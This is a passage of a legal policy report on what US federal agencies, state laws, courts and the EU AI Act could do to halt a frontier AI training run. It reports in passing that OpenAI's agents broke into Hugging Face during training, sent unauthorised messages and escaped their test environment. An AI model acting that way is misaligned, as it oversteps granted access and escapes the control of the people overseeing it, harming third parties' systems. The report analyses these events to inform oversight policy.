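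Rozenshtein considers whether the government could control a model's answers instead. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. Working attack code might therefore qualify as technology, and the user certainly receives it. But Lutnick named the two models as a whole in his letter and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone build. This theory would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

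The weights fit the law best of the three possible targets. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the model, so giving them to a foreign national looks much more like a release of technology. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers.

No court has ruled on BIS's reading of the law. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). BIS can therefore rely on the same reading again, and the next company to receive such an order would have to decide within hours whether to comply.

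### Could the same power stop a training run?

BIS does not appear to have tried this, so any answer has to rest on the wording of the rules. Its legal position would in one way be better than it was in June, because the people who train a model work directly with its weights, design and source code. BIS could name an unfinished model in an is-informed letter and require a licence before any foreign national worked on it. Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading of the June letter could already cover foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

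Such a letter could badly disrupt a run. Rozenshtein calls foreign talent key to AI's development and warns that a control on weights could shut out researchers whom a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the impact on American business.

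The computation could still continue, though, because citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under these rules. A developer could legally hand the run to a team made up of them, though it would probably lose time and expertise. A smaller team might also monitor the model less closely, which would work against an order meant to improve safety. The power would be stronger against a developer that trained in several countries, because moving the weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export.

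The same gap exists for internal deployment. For two weeks in June, Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, but the letter did not stop its American employees from using the model to build the next one.

BIS might also not know about the run, because no federal law requires a developer to tell the bureau about one. Another problem is that the provision on military intelligence concerns who might obtain a technology. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the danger was that a developer had lost control of its own models, and no foreign buyer or spy was involved. To stop a similar run, officials would have to present a loss of control as a risk of foreign diversion, and a judge might not accept that.

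Federal officials could make a more natural case about espionage. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told The Information that a Saudi employee of OpenAI had planted a listening device, according to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. He said foreign nationals carry some risk, even though most are not bad actors. He wanted companies to tighten their own security, but did not propose barring foreign staff from training runs.

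### Voluntary vetting

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of models with strong cyber capabilities. Officials have no veto at the end of the review. If their tests found something alarming, they would have to find another legal power or persuade the developer to wait.

In practice, persuasion has worked. On 26 June, before the new framework was ready, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. OpenAI had no formal order to challenge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that both this restriction and the one on Anthropic ended within weeks through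 informal negotiation.

A company that receives such a request now knows what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that the bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the process in the executive order, and that companies now knew this. Vetting is therefore legally voluntary, but refusing it is risky for any company that wants to sell its model. Refusing is much less risky for a developer that keeps a model for its own research.

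In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation threatened Anthropic's government business but did not stop it from training or releasing models. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

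### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could uncover a dangerous run, but a company that ignored the findings would have broken only a voluntary promise. If the company had also advertised its compliance, regulators might have a legal claim against it for misleading the public.

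On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force is meant to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its announced work does not include ordering a company to stop training.

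Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has described a plan to develop standards for developers from existing criminal and civil statutes, and to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force will also audit how companies carry out the accord, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Kupor has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials can still check compliance and take enforcement action. This could give the government better information about training than it has now.

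He doesn't want a general slowdown. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says there is "no magical kill switch", because other countries would continue to advance the technology. This argument against slowing the whole American industry is weaker when applied to stopping one run that has gone wrong, since a faulty model may be of little use to the country that builds it.

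Legal experts doubt that existing laws will be enough, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, has the narrower aim of pursuing foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

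### The FTC investigation

The FTC enforces consumer protection law and can compel companies to answer questions. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had sent both companies subpoenas, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requires records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

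The subpoenas could let officials see internal records that a company would prefer not to share, which voluntary vetting cannot do. The FTC might learn, for instance, who at OpenAI saw the warnings before the July breach and what they did about them. But it issued the subpoenas about three months after the breach, and a training run can finish in that time.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop. The simplest case would be over a false claim about safety. Challenging a training run itself would be harder. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits do not outweigh that injury. Such injury is hard to show when consumers do not yet use the model. The FTC would have a stronger case if the agents in a run had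 already broken into other companies' systems, because it has previously acted against businesses that failed to protect consumers' data. Even then, a court might order the company to isolate the agents better and let the training continue.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone. Like other penalties, this liability would apply only after the harm.

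### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence contracts first. President Biden relied on it for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. A president might try to use it to displace a training run by assigning the developer's chips to government work. The wording on allocation is broad, but Congress wrote the law mainly to get things produced. No court has decided whether the president could use it to order a company to leave its chips idle.

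The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, suits hosted models better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The *Harvard Law Review* essay still considers it a weaker basis for the June order. The act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The president's powers under the act also require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property or transaction, and a training run by an American company in the United States may involve neither.

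The essay also examines Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. The order targets imports from foreign adversaries, so it would be an odd basis for stopping an American company from building its own model.

### Fast discretion and its critics

Michael, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has made the boldest claim about federal power. He told The Information that the executive has many tools for controlling companies that do not cooperate. His examples, all forms of export control, were limits on exporting technology that could benefit adversaries, full export controls, and restrictions on foreign nationals' use of software. These tools could keep a model from foreigners, and in June they kept one from everyone, but he named no tool for stopping a training run.

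He has also opposed regulating models before release. In September, he said he didn't know what regulation would have stopped the Hugging Face breach and that agencies should enforce existing law when problems occur, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks. He therefore favors few advance rules and wide freedom for officials to step in later.

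The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to this combination. It argues that officials can declare a model unfit for release without publishing criteria, setting a threshold, giving public reasons or allowing an appeal. A company that knows this may agree to almost anything in a supposedly voluntary negotiation. The institute also fears that a president could punish a developer for its models' political views, and that without published reasons a company cannot get a court to examine the decision.

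Its last point is a little too strong, since Legion did file a case. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, which leaves a challenger with fewer arguments. A developer also has good reason not to sue officials who can restore its product within days. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its product was back online before the courts could rule.

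The argument for letting officials act quickly at their own discretion is that once a foreign laboratory has copied a dangerous ability, no American order can take it back. Hoefer would like clearer standards but thinks a government may reasonably decide that it cannot wait for certainty. He describes two ways to choose which models to control. Officials could control only models that add to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare but require a great deal of technical knowledge. Or they could control any model with a sensitive ability, which would be easier to administer and would cover nearly every frontier model.

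Anthropic assumed the first approach in June when it argued in its defence that other models could find the same flaws. Lutnick never said which approach he was using. The House members asked him whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic's models, and what the company would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

Officials could answer such questions in advance without losing much speed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in an existing category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know the rule, and the bureau could still act on the day a model met the criteria. Published criteria would also help a court tell whether officials had singled out one company. But the criteria would not extend export law to a run staffed entirely by Americans. When asked at the July hearing about making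 rules in advance, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

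## What can US states and courts stop?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on reports, audits and fines, and none gives a state official a clear power to stop a training run. Older, broader laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance could in principle allow a judge to order a developer to stop. Since September 2026, Florida, eight other states and a group of nonprofits have asked judges for such orders, and none is known to have succeeded.

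### Duties and fines

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law gives the office no power to order changes in response.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

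The July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that California did not require it to report the breach. The agents' unauthorised messages during training might count as deception, but the attorney general would have to show that the messages indicated a higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation.

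Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue. Anthropic also spends an estimated $33 million a day on computing for training, research and internal use, or $1 million every 44 minutes. A company that had promised in its framework to halt could therefore lose more by idling all that computing for an hour than by paying the maximum fine for one broken promise. However, the attorney general might count several violations, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers and investors.

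Independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028 and should make it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed. But an audit normally examines what a company has already done, so a training run may be over by the time auditors review it.

Two further California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, also concern outside assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that defence but could have continued training. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. A register could make audits more credible, but it would not give anyone the power to act on an unfavourable audit.

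If a large developer trains a model in New York without filing the disclosure statement required by the RAISE Act, the state's attorney general may be able to get a court order against it through a separate law. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. A judge might therefore halt the training, but the company could end the halt by filing the statement.

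### What legislators dropped

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer also had to describe in its safety protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown.

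The bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. This ban would have covered much internal deployment but not the training run. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and early drafts explicitly allowed a court to order the deletion of a model's weights.

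Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are reasonable objections to the bill's scope, but they aren't arguments against a shutdown capability for the models it did cover.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a similar ban. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as a fine. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum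 fines by 90 per cent.

| Text | Limit on the model itself | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Shutdown capability before training; no release or ordinary use at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No deployment at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
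| California SB 53 | None beyond the developer's own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None, once the developer has filed its statement | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53. SB 1047's maximum would also have grown with the size of the run.

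### What a plaintiff must show

A court has real authority to halt a training run by injunction, because a company that disobeys is in contempt and the judge can impose further penalties until it complies. But it is hard to get a judge to grant an injunction before any catastrophe has happened.

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show four things:

- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
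- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship favours an order.
- An order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether the navy's sonar training would injure whales. The Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. California's courts weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer while the case is pending, and a strong showing on one can offset a weaker showing on the other. That helps plaintiffs who allege an enormous harm, but they still need a legal claim with some prospect of success.

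US courts have already ruled on an attempt to stop an experiment that some people feared would end in disaster. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue and that the US government did not control the collider.

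In 1984, opponents of genetic engineering persuaded a federal judge to block the University of California from releasing modified bacteria outdoors. An appeals court upheld that part of his order the next year. The plaintiffs had to prove only that a federal agency had approved the experiment without an adequate environmental review, not that the bacteria were dangerous. No agency approves training runs, so opponents of a run have no similar procedural mistake to challenge.

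### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They say California law lets them seek a freeze without waiting for mass casualties, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

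The four nonprofits want two bans (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The first would stop each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the suit. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research to build more capable AI. Together the bans would cover training, release and an important part of internal deployment.

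The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that is unfair or breaks another law. They argue that the companies are violating state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). A public nuisance interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law should help them hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did in July, but it doesn't make a future catastrophe easier to prove.

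No order was in force the day after the filing, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### Obstacles to a freeze

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have a personal stake in the dispute. Federal courts require an injury that is certainly impending, or at least a substantial risk of one, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing just by spending money to oppose a policy. California's courts are less strict. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can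 meet this test by diverting staff and resources to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. They probably have a better chance of establishing standing in San Francisco than in a federal court.

Ripeness is a related problem. Courts avoid ruling on disputes that depend on events that may never happen, and the models the nonprofits want to ban don't exist yet. The plaintiffs can answer that training is already under way and that existing agents have broken into companies' systems and government databases. This makes the dispute more concrete, but a judge could still address only those known faults and postpone ruling on future models.

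Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI development leading to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. But Amodei's figure was a guess about AI as a whole, and it doesn't show how likely any one company's next model is to cause a disaster.

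The plaintiffs also emphasise that developers do not fully understand their models. Hetzscholdt, who finds their evidence of safety problems substantial, replies that developers may still be able to control what they do not fully understand. People use aircraft and medicines without predicting every effect, because they can test and monitor the risks. The July breach is better evidence for the plaintiffs because OpenAI's controls failed. It supports an order about how companies test their agents more directly than it supports a freeze on every more capable model.

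Judges may refuse to hear evidence about extinction if the legal claim doesn't require it. Elon Musk repeatedly testified about the danger in his case against OpenAI, which concerned its turn towards profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped him on his third day because the subject was outside the scope of the case, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). The nonprofits have made catastrophic risk central to their claim, so the same objection should not work against them.

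**The role of the courts.** When a Hawaii resident sued in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it safe, the company argued that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. California's courts can similarly decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would draw them into complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators. This may be the most serious obstacle for the nonprofits. California's legislature debated frontier AI for years and chose transparency duties in SB 53, so a judge may be reluctant to impose something far stricter. But the legislature did not expressly approve the conduct that the nonprofits complain about, and a public nuisance is not lawful just because the legislature hasn't addressed it.

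The companies could argue that a freeze violates their First Amendment right to free speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 a federal appeals court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The defence looks weaker against a freeze on training than against a ban on release, since nobody receives a message from an unfinished model. But a developer would reply that the Constitution protects writing a book as well as selling it.

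The plaintiffs would also need an order that a company could understand and a judge could enforce. One model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than another, so the parties would dispute which was "more capable". The order would limit each company to the level of its own best model, which would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead in November. Chinese developers and other companies outside the case could continue. A court could appoint an expert to inspect the defendants' training, but the expert would need the same access to records and chips as a regulator.

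Lawyers already doubted in September that anyone could use the courts to stop AI before a disaster, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can sue more easily than private groups because they can generally enforce consumer law without having suffered a loss themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over alleged harms from ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a state judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His request is less drastic than the nonprofits' freeze because OpenAI could continue if an outside assessor approved.

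Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer law requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win the case. He used warnings from inside OpenAI as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reported that Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had written of "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

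Even if he wins, the order may not stop the training. The provision he cites makes an injunction effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would have force beyond Florida. A judge could keep ChatGPT from children in Florida much more easily than stop a training run in another state. The nonprofits chose a better location in this respect, because four of the five defendants have their headquarters in or near San Francisco.

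Uthmeier's claims are also mostly about misleading customers and harming users. Courts normally fit an order to the violation the plaintiff has proved, and a ban on unapproved training goes well beyond correcting false claims about a chatbot. OpenAI responded to the motion by pointing out that it had already paused training of its most capable models. Judges are often wary of this defence, because a company that has stopped voluntarily can start again. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

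On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Among other things, they want to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Reuters' *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). If a judge granted that wording, OpenAI would not know how to comply, because researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned and people disagree about which human values should count.

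### Why liability does not halt a run

Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Like a fine, it leaves the developer to decide whether to continue, and the developer may wait years to learn how much it has to pay. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a gunman killed two people. It argued that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, the two sides were still arguing over whether the claims were valid (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

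Liability also does too little to deter the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a training run has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the value expected for Anthropic at its stock-market listing, could lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $1.4 billion. It would therefore take account of only 14 per cent of the expected harm, even if every victim were certain to win in court.

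Insurers could fill some of this gap by refusing cover or demanding better safeguards before a run begins. But according to Athrappully, Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Lawsuits can still force a company to hand over internal records, which a judge or regulator could then use to justify an order. Lawsuits may also make executives more guarded. Uthmeier and the nonprofits both built their cases on the companies' public warnings, so a cautious lawyer would now advise a developer to say less about the risks it sees.

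## What can governments outside the United States stop?

Outside the United States, the European Union has the most detailed legal powers over frontier models. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, keep it off the European market and fine its developer. The Commission has no explicit power to stop a training run, and lawyers disagree about whether it can act on a model that a developer keeps to itself. The United Kingdom and Japan rely mostly on cooperation, and South Korea can order a company to correct a violation. China's government could probably stop a run faster than any of them, though not through its published AI rules.

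### The Commission's powers

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical and safety documents that the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. The developer has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading or incomplete reply. These requests could reveal a great deal about a training run, but only if officials know enough to ask about it.

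If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects the developer of breaking the rules. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), from July, lets the Commission demand access for evaluators to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where that is necessary to protect the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing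 Act* page. On paper, it could let officials see more of a model than OpenAI's own leaders could see of their agents before the July breach.

Article 93 covers what the Commission can do about a problem. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of request:

- The developer must take steps to comply with certain duties under the Act.
- The developer must reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
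- The developer must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" makes these measures sound optional, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to a model's availability on the market, so a developer could comply with a request for any of them and still train the model further or use it internally. The Commission's best basis for halting training is probably a request to reduce a risk, because under the Act systemic risks can come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If evaluators found that a model was becoming more dangerous with each week of reinforcement learning, the Commission could argue that only a pause would reduce the risk enough. The developer would reply that legislators listed the most drastic measures and did not include a halt to training. No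 court has settled this, and the Commission would need to complete an evaluation before it could request a pause.

In talks with the AI Office about a systemic risk, a developer could also offer to pause. The Commission can then make that promise binding and reopen the case if the developer breaks the promise. This might be the easiest way to get an enforceable pause under EU law, but it requires the developer's consent.

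In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The listed measures include keeping a model off the market, and the list is open-ended, so the Commission might try to order a halt to training. But an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, so a developer would have a good argument that the Commission can't use one to create a power the Act doesn't contain.

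### Fines and expert alerts

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to ignoring a recall and to withholding a document.

These fines are much larger than those in the US state laws. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the $16.29 billion of the first half, the maximum fine would be about $977 million, nearly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. That is also roughly what Anthropic spends in a month on computing for training, research and internal use. A developer that expected to gain a large lead by finishing a run might still accept the fine.

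The Commission can't fine a developer quickly, because it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it sets no rate for them.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. At least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel would need 31 votes. The Commission may then use any of its powers but doesn't have to. Employees and companies that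 build on a model can also report suspected violations directly, through channels described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### When do the duties begin?

All these powers concern general-purpose AI models and their providers, but the Act excludes much of the work of developing one. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. According to the Future of Life Institute, Recital 25 in the Act's explanatory preamble confirms that the exemption covers research aimed at a product.

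According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's duties apply from the start of pretraining if the model qualifies as general-purpose. The Code of Practice also calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether the model eventually reaches the European market. But while a run is under way, outsiders can't be sure what the company plans, and the company may not have decided. If it later releases the model in Europe, the Commission can examine what it did during training and has five years from that conduct to impose a fine, but the run will already be over.

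The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a US developer trains a model in Texas, using computation far above the EU threshold, and decides never to release it. The developer's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

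While the model is in training, the Commission has very little information about it. The research exemption probably applies, so the developer doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission might learn something indirectly if the company sells other models in Europe. Developers that have signed the Code must describe how they have used each covered model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The documents for a commercial model might therefore mention an internal model that engineers used to improve it.

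The law becomes less clear once engineers start using the finished model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues in detail that the Act can apply to such use. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union". A model alone is not a system, but engineers usually connect a frontier model to files, software tools and permissions, and the combination is a system. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. On this reading, a coding agent available only to staff in a company's Dublin office could bring the underlying model under the Act.

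Recital 97 also contains the best argument against this reading, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. Under the recital, the duties should "in any case" not apply to a model used purely internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential for serving outside customers or affects people's rights in the EU, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

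A model that screens every message sent to a public chatbot is clearly essential to that product. A model that engineers use to design its successor is harder to classify. The Commission could point out that Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement to investors as central to its business. But research that may lead to a product next year isn't obviously essential to one on sale today.

The developer might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which regulates product development more strictly than controlled laboratory experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would be science, while using a model to get more work out of a company's chips would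 be product development. He concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. Still, a company would struggle to claim a solely scientific purpose for a model its engineers use every day to improve commercial products.

A model could also come under the Act by escaping its test environment. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but considered the Act applicable if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. This would be a sensible rule, but the Act's text gives it little support. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.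 OpenAI never meant its agents to leave the test, so their escape does not clearly fit that definition. Lawyers are already contesting the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

| What the developer does | Does the Act apply? | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model in Texas and plans no release | Probably not | Ask about the company's other models in the EU |
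| Lets US engineers use it for research | Probably not, unless this use is essential to a product in the EU or affects people's rights there | If the Act applies, demand information, evaluate the model and request measures |
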